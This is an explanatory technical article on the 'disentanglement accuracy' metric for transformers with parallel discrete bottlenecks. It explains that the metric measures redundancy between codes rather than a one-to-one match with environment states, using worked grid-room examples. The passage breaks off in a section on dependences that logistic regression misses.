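# Disentanglement accuracy and the match between latent codes and environment states

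## World models, latent codes and what a one-to-one match would mean

Disentanglement accuracy is a score for neural networks that summarise their history in several discrete codes at once. It measures how often a simple classifier, given all of those codes but one, guesses the missing one correctly. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced it for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts what an agent will see next as it moves around a room. People who want to interpret such a network hope that each code stands for one condition of the room, such as the agent being on the third square of the second row. Despite its name, the score tests whether the codes are independent of one another, and a high score means that they are not. The calculation does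 not use the agent's true position, so it does not test whether codes match conditions of the room.

### States, observations and world models

The state of an environment is its true condition at a given moment. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at that moment, which is usually much less than the full state. In Dedieu and colleagues' main example, the environment is a grid of 15 by 20 squares, each in one of four colours. The agent picks one of four actions, moves, and receives the colour of the square it lands on. The state is the square the agent is on, and the observation is that square's colour. If the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is. It has no map of the grid, and nothing in its data indicates that action 1 means "up".

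The room's three hundred squares share four colours, so each colour covers 75 squares on average, and the agent learns very little about its position from seeing one. This is perceptual aliasing, in which different states produce the same observation. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in partially observed environments the mapping from states to observations is often many-to-one. Dedieu and colleagues made their room harder still by repeating a patch of 4 by 4 squares in two places, so that even a short walk inside the patch yields the same colours in both. The agent can tell the two places apart only from a longer history of colours and actions.

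What counts as the state depends on the environment and on what the reader wants to know. Dedieu and colleagues also used simulated 3D rooms, where the agent can turn 90 degrees left or right or step forward. Its view depends on the direction it faces, so the state is a position together with a heading. The map they extracted from the network has four nodes for each location, one per heading. Someone who treated position alone as the state would find four codes per location instead of one and would wrongly report this as a fault in the model.

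The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a world model as something that lets an agent form a compact representation of its environment and predict how the environment may change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reserves the term for a simplified image of the world that a simple function can read off a network's internal activity. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is the living room, the input is what the camera records, and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan, provided that the network's internals contain it. On this definition, a network that its designers call a world model may not contain one. Good predictions do not show that it does, since a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. Whether latent codes match environment states is also a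 question about a network's internals, because it concerns what the network's summary of the past represents as well as how well the network predicts.

### From a continuous vector to a numbered code

After each observation the transformer holds a summary of the history so far, in the form of a vector of 256 real numbers. Two different walks that end on the same square will rarely produce exactly the same vector, so there is no ready-made list of internal states to inspect. Vector quantization supplies one. It replaces the continuous vector by the nearest entry in a finite, learned list. If $y$ is the vector and $d_1, \dots, d_K$ are the entries, the operation returns the index

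$$\phi(y) = \underset{k = 1, \dots, K}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lVert y - d_k \rVert^2$$

and the network carries on with $d_{\phi(y)}$ in place of $y$. The entries are the latent codes, each named by its index, and the layer that makes the replacement is a discrete bottleneck. In the model of Dedieu and colleagues, the layers behind the bottleneck receive only the chosen entry and the next action or actions. Whatever the entry leaves out about the past cannot affect the prediction.

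Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the technique in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* and used it to compress images, sound and video. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so they copy the gradient from the output of the lookup straight to its input. One extra term in the training objective pulls each entry towards the vectors matched to it, and another keeps those vectors close to that entry. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the aim is for each entry to summarise a cluster of the network's outputs.

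A cluster does not necessarily correspond to a square. The training objective rewards correct predictions and has no term for squares. Histories that end on the same square allow the same futures, so training encourages the network to place their vectors together, but only indirectly. The length of the lists does not force a match either, because each list has 1,000 entries and the room has 300 squares, so a square can have several codes.

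Dedieu and colleagues often use four bottlenecks side by side, mainly because this speeds up training. The same vector goes to all four, and each has its own list and returns its own index. The model therefore assigns a tuple of four indices to every moment, and this code tuple as a whole replaces the single index of the simpler model.

### One-to-one matches, surplus codes and merged states

Suppose an observer records the agent's true square and the active code at every step of many walks. The match is one-to-one if each square always comes with the same code and each code always comes with the same square. The match fails if the model has surplus codes, meaning two or more codes that stand for the same square, or merged states, meaning one code that is active on two or more squares.

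Surplus codes make the map larger. If two codes stand for the same square, a map with one node per code shows that square twice, and the reader has to work out that both nodes are the same place. Visits to the square are also split between the two nodes, which leaves less evidence about each. Both nodes are still accurate, because whenever either is active the agent is on that square, and the moves out of it lead to real neighbours.

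Merging distinct states makes the extracted map wrong. Dedieu and colleagues show this in a version of the room with twelve colours, where the middle of the repeated patch contains four squares whose neighbours have the same colours in both copies. A network trained to predict only the next observation did not need to separate the copies, and it gave each of these squares the same code as its counterpart. When such a code is active, the next colour is perfectly predictable, but the agent's location is ambiguous. The two copies of the patch touch at these four nodes on the map, so distant parts of the room look close together, and planning software that relies on the map proposes routes that do not exist. Continuous representations can have the same problem. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) argues that those that fail to distinguish causally distinct states are a poor foundation for a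 model of the dynamics.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, draw nearly the same distinction without looking inside the network. They treat the world as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, and compare the continuations that a model allows after different sequences of moves. A compression error occurs when two sequences lead to the same state but the model allows different continuations after them. A distinction error occurs when two sequences lead to different states and the model misses the continuations that distinguish them. Compression errors correspond to surplus codes, and distinction errors to merged states. However, two codes for the same square produce no compression error if they yield identical predictions, so a behavioural test does not detect this harmless surplus.

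Their work also shows that next-step accuracy is a poor measure of merging. In one variant of Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column the same probability merges all positions into one. Yet a column stays open until it is full, so on a board 1,000 rows high the model predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states. Similarly, transformers that they trained on taxi routes in Manhattan predicted valid turns nearly every time, but the street map implied by the predictions contained streets with physically impossible orientations, and route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

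In an aliased room, codes cannot match squares one-to-one at the start of a walk. After a single observation the history consists of one colour, so the network must assign the same code to every square of that colour. This code merges dozens of squares. It may also be surplus, because each of those squares can have another code that is used once the agent's location can be inferred from the history. Dedieu and colleagues found a large group of codes that appear rarely and early in the walks, and they interpret these as representing the agent's uncertainty. Such codes should not be counted as errors, because they correctly summarise what can be inferred from the history. It makes more sense to look for a match among the codes that are active once the agent has had time to locate itself.

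### Two meanings of "redundant"

Redundancy can mean that a model has two codes for one state, or that the parts of a single code tuple carry the same information. Disentanglement accuracy detects the second kind, which only models with several bottlenecks can have.

Latent codes can match environment states one-to-one even when the parts of each code are completely redundant. For example, a model might have two bottlenecks that each give every square its own number, using different numberings. The corner square is always (17, 204), its neighbour is always (3, 88), and so on. Either number determines the other, so the parts are completely redundant, but each square still has exactly one tuple and no two squares share one.

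Suppose one bottleneck encodes the row and the other the column, and the row bottleneck has two interchangeable entries for row 3, which it uses at random. Every square in row 3 then has two tuples, one more than it needs. But if the agent visits all squares equally often, the row entry doesn't help predict the column. The row-and-column code would therefore pass a test of whether the parts predict each other, despite its surplus tuples, while the doubled numbering would fail even though it matches the room perfectly.

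### What disentanglement means

The row-and-column code is close to what researchers usually mean by a disentangled representation. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, describe it as one that independently captures the true factors underlying the data, a factor being an aspect of the state that can vary on its own, such as the row, the column or the heading. They add that no definition has unanimous support. (*Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, for one, uses the word for separating the state from noise, with no need to divide the state into parts.) Their review works with three properties:

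- Modularity: each part of the code responds to at most one factor.
- Compactness: each factor affects as few parts of the code as possible, ideally one.
- Explicitness: the values of the factors can be recovered from the code.

Compactness is the disputed criterion. A heading stored as a single angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 as the agent turns through north, whereas its sine and cosine change smoothly. Storing both is less compact, and the two numbers are not independent, since either one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Few people would call this representation entangled, so some dependence between parts is compatible with disentanglement, as long as the dependent parts describe the same factor.

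Dedieu and colleagues refer to this review when they define their metric. For them, disentanglement requires that the bottlenecks be independent and that each explain a distinct factor of the data. They state that the metric estimates only independence, so it is a partial test even of disentanglement.

A code can match the states one-to-one without being disentangled. Examples are a single bottleneck that numbers the squares in arbitrary order and the doubled numbering above. A tuple whose parts are the sum and the difference of the row and column numbers also identifies every square, but a step to the next row changes both parts. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) makes the same point with a rotation, which loses no information but mixes all the factors. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example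 for continuous representations, in which a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one internal variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, adjusting it for the cup can shift the knife too, even though the whole representation contains both positions and predicts perfectly well.

Whether the converse holds depends on how much the definition of disentanglement requires. A tuple that records whether the row and the column are each odd or even meets both of the conditions that Dedieu and colleagues list, because its parts are independent (again if the agent visits all squares equally often) and each describes a different factor. Yet it has only four values for 300 squares. Zhang and Sugiyama give the extreme example of a code that never changes, which is perfectly modular but useless, and conclude that a definition must require explicitness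 as well as modularity. Explicitness prevents a code from giving the same value to states that differ in a listed factor, since that factor could not then be recovered. States that differ only in unlisted factors can still share a code, so a code for row and column can be fully disentangled with respect to position and still merge the four headings of an agent in a 3D room.

Explicitness does not rule out surplus codes in an aliased environment. Zhang and Sugiyama assume that identical observations always come from identical factors and that the code depends on the observation alone, so each state has exactly one code by construction. The first assumption fails in a room whose squares share four colours, because different squares can produce the same observation. The code then has to depend on the history, and many histories end on the same square. The model can therefore use several tuples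 for one square, even when each tuple describes row and column in separate parts and both are perfectly recoverable.

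## The experiments that introduced disentanglement accuracy

Dedieu and colleagues designed their network for route planning. An ordinary transformer trained on the same walks predicts the next colour almost perfectly, but a planner can only use it to simulate long walks, one of which may happen to reach the target. A discrete bottleneck gives the planner a finite list of codes that it can use as places on a map. The network trained faster with four bottlenecks than with one, so the researchers used disentanglement accuracy to answer a side question, whether the four represent different things.

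### The transformer with discrete bottlenecks

A walk is a sequence $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_N$, where $x_n$ is the colour that the agent receives at step $n$ and $a_n$ is the action it takes next. The network turns each colour and each action into a vector of 256 numbers and feeds these vectors, in order, to a causal transformer, whose output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones. The transformer is small, with four layers and eight attention heads, and returns one output vector for each colour and each action.

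Dedieu and colleagues send the transformer's output at each colour $x_n$ to the bottlenecks. They call this output $T_{2n-1}$ because $x_n$ is item $2n-1$ in the sequence. It depends on the whole history up to $x_n$ but not on the action $a_n$. It therefore has to be useful whichever way the agent moves next, so it must contain the colours that all four moves would lead to. This pushes the network towards describing the agent's surroundings rather than a single upcoming colour. The ordinary transformer that they trained for comparison predicts from the output at the action instead.

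With $M$ bottlenecks of $K = 1000$ codes each, and $\phi^{(i)}$ for the lookup in bottleneck $i$, the code tuple at step $n$ is

$$s_n = \left(\phi^{(1)}(T_{2n-1}), \dots, \phi^{(M)}(T_{2n-1})\right).$$

The network joins the $M$ chosen entries end to end, appends the vector for the action $a_n$, and passes the result through two more layers, which output a probability for each possible next colour. Training raises the probability of the colour the agent actually receives.

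Because networks that predict only the next colour merged squares in the repeated patch, Dedieu and colleagues also trained networks to predict the next $S$ colours, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}^{S}_{\text{obs}}(n) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=0}^{S-1} \log p\left(x_{n+s+1} \mid x_1, a_1, \dots, x_n, a_n, \dots, a_{n+s}\right).$$

They set $S = 3$ in the rooms. The network receives the next three actions but none of the colours in between, so all its information about the room has to come from the code tuple. A second remedy keeps $S = 1$ and adds another target, the codes that a slowly updated copy of the network assigns to the next step.

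Each room has 2,048 random walks of 400 observations for training and another 2,048 walks for testing. Training runs for 25,000 steps.

### Why four bottlenecks

Every 1,000 training steps, Dedieu and colleagues checked how many colours in the training data each network predicted correctly. For the rooms with four colours, the table gives the step at which accuracy first exceeded 98%, averaged over ten rooms.

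| Training objective | One bottleneck | Four bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 9,400 | 4,300 |
| Next colour and next code | 9,300 | 4,500 |
| Next three colours | 8,300 | 4,000 |

The checks are far apart, but the gap is several times wider than the interval between them. When the task was to predict three colours, all ten networks with four bottlenecks passed the threshold at the same check.

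In these rooms the extra bottlenecks save time without improving the final predictions. With $S = 3$, test accuracy is 99.06% with one bottleneck and 99.00% with four. The extra bottlenecks matter much more in the simulated 3D rooms. After 1,000 steps, networks trained with $S = 3$ and four bottlenecks predicted 99.63% of the training observations correctly, compared with 28.05% for those with one. The single-bottleneck networks never converged and ended with a test accuracy of 58.51%. Training with one bottleneck was also slow or got stuck in 2D rooms with twelve colours.

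Dedieu and colleagues also tried a single bottleneck that reserves a separate subset of codes for each observation, and it learned the 3D rooms. They did not adopt it because it would struggle in a new room with unfamiliar colours, where it could not reuse the codes it had already learned. They therefore chose four bottlenecks for practical reasons, and the design does not assign a different aspect of the room to each.

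### How to compute the metric

One could test independence directly by comparing how often each code tuple occurs with how often it would occur if its parts were unrelated. With four lists of 1,000 codes, however, there are $10^{12}$ possible tuples, and the test walks contain only about 819,000 moments. The same obstacle comes up in audio compression. *BSCodec* (2025), which describes a system that turns sound into several layers of codes, deals with it by analysing consecutive layers two at a time. Dedieu and colleagues train classifiers instead, which lets them use all the remaining indices at once:

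1. Run the trained network over the training walks and the test walks, and record the code tuple at every step.
2. Choose one bottleneck as the target. Write each of the other $M-1$ indices as a one-hot vector, which has $K$ entries, all zero except for a 1 at the position of the index. Join these vectors into a single input $z$. With four bottlenecks, $z$ has 3,000 entries, of which three are 1.
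3. Train a logistic regression on the tuples from the training walks to predict the target index from $z$.
4. Record how often its prediction is correct on the test walks.
5. Do the same for every other bottleneck, and average the $M$ accuracies.

Let $y$ be the one-hot vector of the target index and $w_k$ the weights for candidate index $k$. If the target is the last bottleneck, the loss at step $n$ is

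$$\mathcal{L}^{(M)}_{\text{disentanglement}}(n) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \frac{\exp(w_k^{\top} z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^{\top} z)}.$$

Only one $y_k$ is 1, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct index. The total loss sums this over all steps. Because $z$ contains just three ones, $w_k^{\top} z$ is a sum of three weights, one for each of the other bottlenecks. If index 17 in one bottleneck always accompanies index 204 in another, training raises the weight that links them until the first is enough to predict the second.

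The classifiers have no intercept and no regularization. Leaving out the intercept costs nothing, since every input has exactly $M-1$ ones and the weights can absorb any constant. Each classifier trains for 5,000 iterations. With $\hat{s}^{(i)}_n$ for the predicted index of bottleneck $i$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of test moments, the score is

$$\text{disentanglement accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{s}^{(i)}_n = s^{(i)}_n\right].$$

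Disentanglement accuracy weights every step of a walk equally, including the first few, when the agent cannot yet have located itself. A network with a single bottleneck has no score, because there is no other bottleneck to predict its index from.

### The scores

In the 15 by 20 rooms with four colours, disentanglement accuracy is 84.99% (±0.56). Dedieu and colleagues do not say which network this figure is for. It is probably the one that predicts three colours ahead, because that is the only network with four bottlenecks in their main results for these rooms.

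The score is higher in the simulated 3D rooms, at 99.06% (±0.06), again for a network with $S = 3$ and four bottlenecks. The agent there sees 64×64-pixel images, which the researchers sort into 128 clusters, and the network receives the cluster number as its observation. Here each index is almost completely determined by the other three.

The third score comes from an experiment on in-context learning, where a network must adapt to a new room from the walk in its input, without changing its weights. Dedieu and colleagues generated many rooms of 6 by 8 squares. The same groups of squares share a colour in every room, but each room has its own four colours from a set of thirty. The network predicts the rank of the next colour among those seen so far, which encourages it to use the same codes in different rooms. After training on 10,000 rooms, it reached a disentanglement accuracy of 94.02%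 (±0.27).

For comparison, Dedieu and colleagues state that independent bottlenecks would score 0.10%, or one in a thousand, which holds if each bottleneck uses all of its codes equally often. In the January 2024 version, they gave the figure as 0.20% in both the main text and the appendix, although the lists already had 1,000 codes. The version published later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, appears to correct a slip. The change does not affect their conclusion, since the scores are hundreds of times higher than either figure. A smaller inconsistency remains in the appendix, where they write that all the scores exceed 85%, although the lowest is 84.99%, which rounds to 85%.

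They also trained networks with four bottlenecks on GINC, a dataset of artificial text, but did not report disentanglement accuracy for them. GINC has a known factored structure, in which each of five "concepts" generates text from two hidden chains with ten states each. A score would therefore have shown whether the bottlenecks remain redundant when the data come from a process with separate parts.

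### Why the codes are redundant

The ICML version adds an explanation that the January version lacks. All four bottlenecks receive the same vector, each compresses it in a very similar way to extract what helps predict the next observation, and nothing gives them an incentive to learn a factorized representation. The training objective bears this out. With $e = T_{2n-1}$ for the vector and $d^{(i)}$ for the entry that bottleneck $i$ selects, the part of the loss that shapes the lists is

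$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bot}}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( \lVert d^{(i)} - \operatorname{sg}(e) \rVert^2 + 0.25\, \lVert \operatorname{sg}(d^{(i)}) - e \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. No term involves two bottlenecks at once. Each list separately tries to approximate the same cloud of vectors, and the loss is the same whether or not the lists end up dividing that cloud in similar ways.

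The prediction loss depends on all four entries together, so it could in principle favour dividing the information among them. But there is little need for this in a room with 300 squares, because a single list of 1,000 codes has enough for all of them, and networks with one bottleneck already predict almost perfectly. More surprisingly, one bottleneck fails to train in the 3D rooms, yet four bottlenecks are even more redundant there than in the 2D rooms. This suggests that the extra bottlenecks help in some way other than dividing the information. Dedieu and colleagues did not test whether the redundancy itself makes training easier.

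Under other conditions, parallel discrete bottlenecks can learn to represent separate factors. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies networks with several "heads", each of which activates exactly one of its units. The input is a scrambled version of several categorical factors, and the network learns many classification tasks at once. The paper proves, for factors that all have the same number of values, that each head must represent exactly one factor if the network solves a sufficiently varied set of tasks perfectly and the heads match the factors in number and size. In an experiment with five factors of five values each and 30 tasks, three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three produced one head per factor.

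Gutheil and colleagues then gave every head ten units, although the factors had only three to nine values. The model solved the tasks in four of five runs, and in those runs each head still represented one factor, with the spare units serving as surplus codes. In the fifth run, the spare units in the head for a three-valued factor carried information about another factor. The researchers warn that larger heads leave more room for such mixing. The bottlenecks of Dedieu and colleagues are very large by this standard, since each could give every square in the room several codes of its own. The comparison is limited because Gutheil and colleagues used labelled tasks and single inputs instead of histories, but it suggests that the size of the lists and the choice of training tasks both affect whether bottlenecks specialise.

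### Redundancy as a limitation

Dedieu and colleagues name two main limitations of their method: its latent space is not disentangled, and the network accepts only categorical observations. They want to change the architecture so that different bottlenecks learn non-redundant representations, and eventually to model environments whose state consists of several variables, with separate transition rules for different parts of the state. A high score is enough to rule out disentanglement as they define it, even though the metric tests only independence and not whether each bottleneck describes a distinct factor.

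Their map-building procedure also takes advantage of the redundancy. It treats two code tuples as the same place if at most one of the four indices differs. This is a sensible way to ignore a stray index if all four carry roughly the same information, but it would not work for a factored code. If one bottleneck encoded the row and another the column, two squares in the same column could have tuples that differ only in the row index, and the procedure would merge them.

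### A name that suggests the opposite

The name "disentanglement accuracy" is easy to misread because an older disentanglement score is also the accuracy of a classifier. Higgins and colleagues proposed the older score for the beta-VAE, a network that compresses an image into several numbers under a penalty that pushes these numbers towards independence. According to *Quantifying the Effects of Enforcing Disentanglement on Variational Autoencoders* (Peychev, Veličković and Liò, 2017), the classifier uses the change in code between two images to identify which true factor changed. A high score counts in favour of disentanglement because it means that the factors change the code in recognisably different ways. In the metric of Dedieu and colleagues, the classifier predicts a code from other codes, and a high score counts against disentanglement.

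A stronger independence penalty should also move the two scores in opposite directions. Peychev and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty tended to raise the beta-VAE score, though the score varied widely between runs. If a similar penalty made discrete bottlenecks more independent, their disentanglement accuracy would fall.

Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, use clearer names for nearly the same quantity. They study networks that represent images by continuous features, and measure how well the other features predict each one. If $X_j$ is a feature, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others, its "predictability" is

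$$\text{Pred}_j = 1 - \min_{F}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(X_{-j}) - X_j\right)^2\right],$$

where $F$ can be any function. The value is 0 if the other features are no help and 1 if they determine $X_j$ completely. When they restrict $F$ to linear functions or to small neural networks, they call the result linear or non-linear "redundancy". They trace the idea to predictability minimization, a method from 1996 by Schmidhuber and colleagues that trains a network to make each of its features hard to predict from the rest.

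An example in the paper shows why it is worth predicting from all the other features together. Suppose that $n-1$ features are independent and the last is their sum, rescaled. The correlation between the last feature and any other is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which becomes tiny as $n$ grows, and the remaining pairs are not correlated at all. Yet any feature can be calculated exactly from the others. A measure that looks at two parts at a time, like the one in *BSCodec*, can largely miss this kind of redundancy. (That measure also runs in the opposite direction to disentanglement accuracy: values near 1 indicate that two layers are nearly independent and use their codes fully.)

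Zollikofer and colleagues also trained networks to reduce predictability. The results were competitive with existing methods, but removing these additional dependencies did not improve performance on later tasks. Their networks process images and have no environment to model, so non-redundant bottlenecks may still be useful in a world model, but that benefit needs to be demonstrated.

### Attempts to train non-redundant codes

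A brief literature search found no later paper that reuses the metric of Dedieu and colleagues, though one may exist, since the search did not cover every paper that cites their work. It also found no transformer of the same kind with discrete bottlenecks trained to be non-redundant.

The closest attempt comes from robotics. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDLAM*, train a network on pairs of consecutive video frames to infer a code for what changed between them, such as a movement of the camera or of an object. The code has four groups of numbers, each with its own bottleneck, and the training objective includes several penalties meant to keep the groups distinct. One of them penalises overlap between the directions of the groups' vectors. For $N$ groups with summary vectors $\bar{a}^{(1)}, \dots, \bar{a}^{(N)}$ it is

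$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mx}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{k<k'} \cos^2\left(\bar{a}^{(k)}, \bar{a}^{(k')}\right).$$

The loss of Dedieu and colleagues has no term like this one, which compares the parts of the code with one another. Yang and colleagues report a modularity score of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier model, and find that changing one group leaves the others nearly unchanged. Some of the gap may come from their choice to score each earlier model as one undivided block. Their codes are continuous and describe changes between frames, whereas those of Dedieu and colleagues are discrete and summarise a history.

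The penalty on overlapping directions does not by itself guarantee that the groups are independent. One group could store a quantity in its first few numbers while another stores an exact copy in its last few. The two vectors would be orthogonal and the penalty zero, even though each group could be computed from the other. A classifier or regression that predicts each group from the rest, as in disentanglement accuracy, would detect the copy.

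## What the score implies, by mathematical analysis

Dedieu and colleagues interpret their scores as evidence of redundancy between bottlenecks. The definition of the metric is enough to work out what redundancy implies about whether codes match squares. The results here are derived from that definition and a few standard inequalities. Neither the results nor the worked examples come from the literature.

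### A match in every bottleneck forces a perfect score

Suppose that each bottleneck, taken alone, matches the squares of the room one-to-one. Let $q$ be the agent's square and $f_i$ the rule that assigns an index in bottleneck $i$ to each square. No two squares share an index, so the index in any other bottleneck $j$ reveals the square, and the square fixes the index in bottleneck $i$:

$$s^{(i)} = f_i(q) = f_i\left(f_j^{-1}(s^{(j)})\right).$$

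An ideal predictor would therefore score 100%. Logistic regression can do the same, because it only needs a large weight between each pair of indices that belong to the same square. If all four of a network's lists matched the room perfectly, they would be redundant, and the network would have the worst possible score for disentanglement.

The result also holds approximately. Say that a bottleneck slips whenever its index differs from the one that normally goes with the agent's square, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of moments at which bottleneck $i$ slips. A predictor that looks up the square from index $j$ and then names the usual index for that square in bottleneck $i$ can fail only when one of the two slips. Its accuracy is at least

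$$1 - \varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j.$$

If each bottleneck slips at no more than 1% of moments, the score should be at least 98%. A score of 84.99% implies that at least one bottleneck slips at 7.5% of moments or more, provided the trained classifier does at least as well as this simple lookup.

Some of these errors must come from the beginning of each walk, before the agent can locate itself. Dedieu and colleagues found that prediction accuracy in these rooms exceeds 99.5% after 30 observations. If the classifier failed at all of the first 30 steps and every bottleneck matched the squares perfectly from then on, the score would still be 370/400, or 92.5%. For the score to fall to 85% this way, the agent would need 60 steps to locate itself, with a wrong guess at each one. Some of the bottlenecks therefore probably do not match the squares one-to-one on their own, even late in a walk. They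 may have surplus codes, or they may divide a little of the information among themselves. In the second case, the whole code tuple could still match the squares perfectly.

The converse of the result is false. With two bottlenecks, a score of 100% means that each index determines the other, so both lists of indices sort the moments of the walks into the same groups. Those groups could correspond to squares or just as well to colours. The calculation uses only the recorded code tuples, so replacing the record of the agent's true positions with a different one would not change the score, even though the codes might no longer match the positions.

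A perfect score implies even less with four bottlenecks. Suppose the first and third bottlenecks encode the row, and the second and fourth encode the column. Each index can be predicted exactly from its copy, so the score is 100%, yet each bottleneck describes only one factor and none identifies the square alone. Dedieu and colleagues suggest that all four bottlenecks compress the same vector in a similar way, which is plausible, but the scores would look the same if pairs of bottlenecks had specialised. In the simulated 3D rooms, where one bottleneck failed to train and four succeeded, a score of 99.06% therefore does not rule out that the four divide the information between them and duplicate it. Predicting each index from one other index at a time would distinguish the two arrangements. In the example, the row index would be fully predictable from its copy and not at all from the column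 index.

### Five codes for four positions

A room with two rows and two columns is enough to show how the score and the match can diverge. The agent is equally likely to be on any of the four squares. This holds in the long run if the agent picks its four moves with equal probability and stays in place at walls, since each step is then as likely as its reverse. The row and column are independent, and each carries one bit of information. The network has two bottlenecks, and an ideal classifier predicts each bottleneck's index from the other's.

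When one bottleneck encodes the row and the other encodes the column, the row does not help the classifier predict the column, so it is right half the time and the score is 50%. The two indices together identify the square, and each square has exactly one index tuple.

When both bottlenecks encode position, each gives the four squares four different indices. Either index then determines the other, and the score is 100%. There is again one tuple for each square.

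The squares in the top row are red, those in the bottom row are blue, and both bottlenecks encode colour. The score is 100%, but the two squares in each row have the same tuple.

If each bottleneck holds the result of its own coin flip, independent of the room, the score is 50% and the tuple contains no information about the square.

**Position plus noise.** Each bottleneck encodes the square and a random bit of its own, so it uses eight codes. The other bottleneck's index identifies the square but not the bit, which leaves two equally likely codes and a score of 50%. The position is always recoverable, but four tuples represent each square.

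A real bottleneck's lookup always returns the same index for the same vector, but it can still behave like the coin flips in the last example. If two walks to the same square produce vectors on either side of the border between two entries, the index depends on an irrelevant detail of the walk. Each list has its own borders, so a detail that changes one index may not change the others.

| Contents of the two bottlenecks | Score | Can the position be recovered? | Do tuples match positions one-to-one? |
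|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Position twice | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Colour twice | 100% | No | No, merged states |
| Coin flips | 50% | No | No, merged states and surplus codes |
| Position plus noise | 50% | Yes | No, surplus codes |

The score can be high or low whether or not the whole tuple matches, so it cannot establish or rule out such a match. A low score does rule out the stricter condition that every bottleneck matches the positions on its own, as long as the classifier is good enough to find the relation between them.

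Checking prediction accuracy as well as the score would rule out a network whose codes are coin flips, since it would predict badly, but would not rule out the colour code. In the two-by-two room, moving up always leads to red, moving down always leads to blue, and moving sideways never changes the colour. A network that stores only the current colour therefore predicts every future colour perfectly and scores 100%, even though it does not distinguish the two columns.

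The colour code is an extreme case because no observer who receives only colours could tell the columns apart. In the larger rooms, networks trained to predict a single colour also merged squares that could have been told apart from a longer history. Some of these networks had four bottlenecks that all received the same vector, as in the networks that separated the squares, so their scores were probably high too. Dedieu and colleagues do not report disentanglement accuracy for them, although comparing the two groups would show directly whether merging affects the metric.

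### The score of independent bottlenecks

The published baseline of 0.10% depends on the assumption that each bottleneck uses all of its codes equally often. If the other indices provide no information about the target, the best strategy is to guess the target's commonest code every time. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, state the general rule that a guess made without any related observation succeeds at most with the probability of the commonest value. For independent bottlenecks, the best possible score is therefore

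$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_k \, p_i(k),$$

where $p_i(k)$ is the share of moments at which bottleneck $i$ uses code $k$. Each maximum is at least $1/K$, and it equals $1/K$ only when all $K$ codes are equally common. The published baseline is the lowest value that this expression can take.

The network is unlikely to use 1,000 codes equally often in a room with only 300 squares. If each bottleneck used 300 codes equally often, one for each square, the baseline would be 1/300, or 0.33%. Rooms in the in-context learning experiment have 48 squares, so using 48 codes equally often would give a baseline of 1/48, or 2.1%, about twenty times the published figure.

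The evidence on how often codes occur is limited to a network with one bottleneck, which has no disentanglement score. Dedieu and colleagues plotted how many times each of its codes appears in the test walks. The network uses its codes very unequally, with the rare codes from the start of the walks clearly separate from the common ones. The chart's axis is marked up to 2,500 appearances, and the test walks contain 819,200 moments, so the most common code appears in roughly 0.3% of them. This is close to what one would expect if the common codes corresponded to individual squares.

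The bottlenecks are clearly dependent, and the correction does not account for the high scores. Independent bottlenecks could reach 84.99% only if their most common codes were active about 85% of the time. If this were true of all four, a single code tuple would cover $0.85^4$, or about 52%, of all moments. That tuple would have to represent a large part of the room, so the network could not predict colours with 99% accuracy.

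The baseline would matter much more for a network that uses few of its codes. In the extreme case, each bottleneck returns the same index at every moment. The classifier is then always right, so the score is 100%, even though the indices are strictly independent, since a constant is independent of everything. Vector quantization does not guarantee that a network uses all its codes. Dedieu and colleagues also tried finite scalar quantization, which they say guarantees dense codebooks, but it failed on their harder in-context experiments.

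One way to account for the baseline is to compute the share of its errors that the classifier removes, $(A-B)/(1-B)$, where $A$ is the score and $B$ is the baseline. In the two-by-two room, this value is zero for both the row-and-column code and coin flips, whose baseline is 50%. It is 43% for position plus noise, where each bottleneck has eight equally common codes, so the baseline is 12.5%. The adjusted value shows that the noisy code is redundant, even though its score is 50%. But it is still computed without the agent's position, so it cannot distinguish row and column from coin flips, or position twice from colour twice.

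### A dependence that logistic regression misses

Bottlenecks can be dependent even when the score is at the baseline, because the classifier may be unable to find the relation between them. The simplest example has three bottlenecks. In the two-by-two room, the first holds the row $r$, the second holds the column $c$, and the third holds their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The third index would arise naturally if the squares were coloured like a chessboard, since a square's colour would then depend on whether its row and column are equal.

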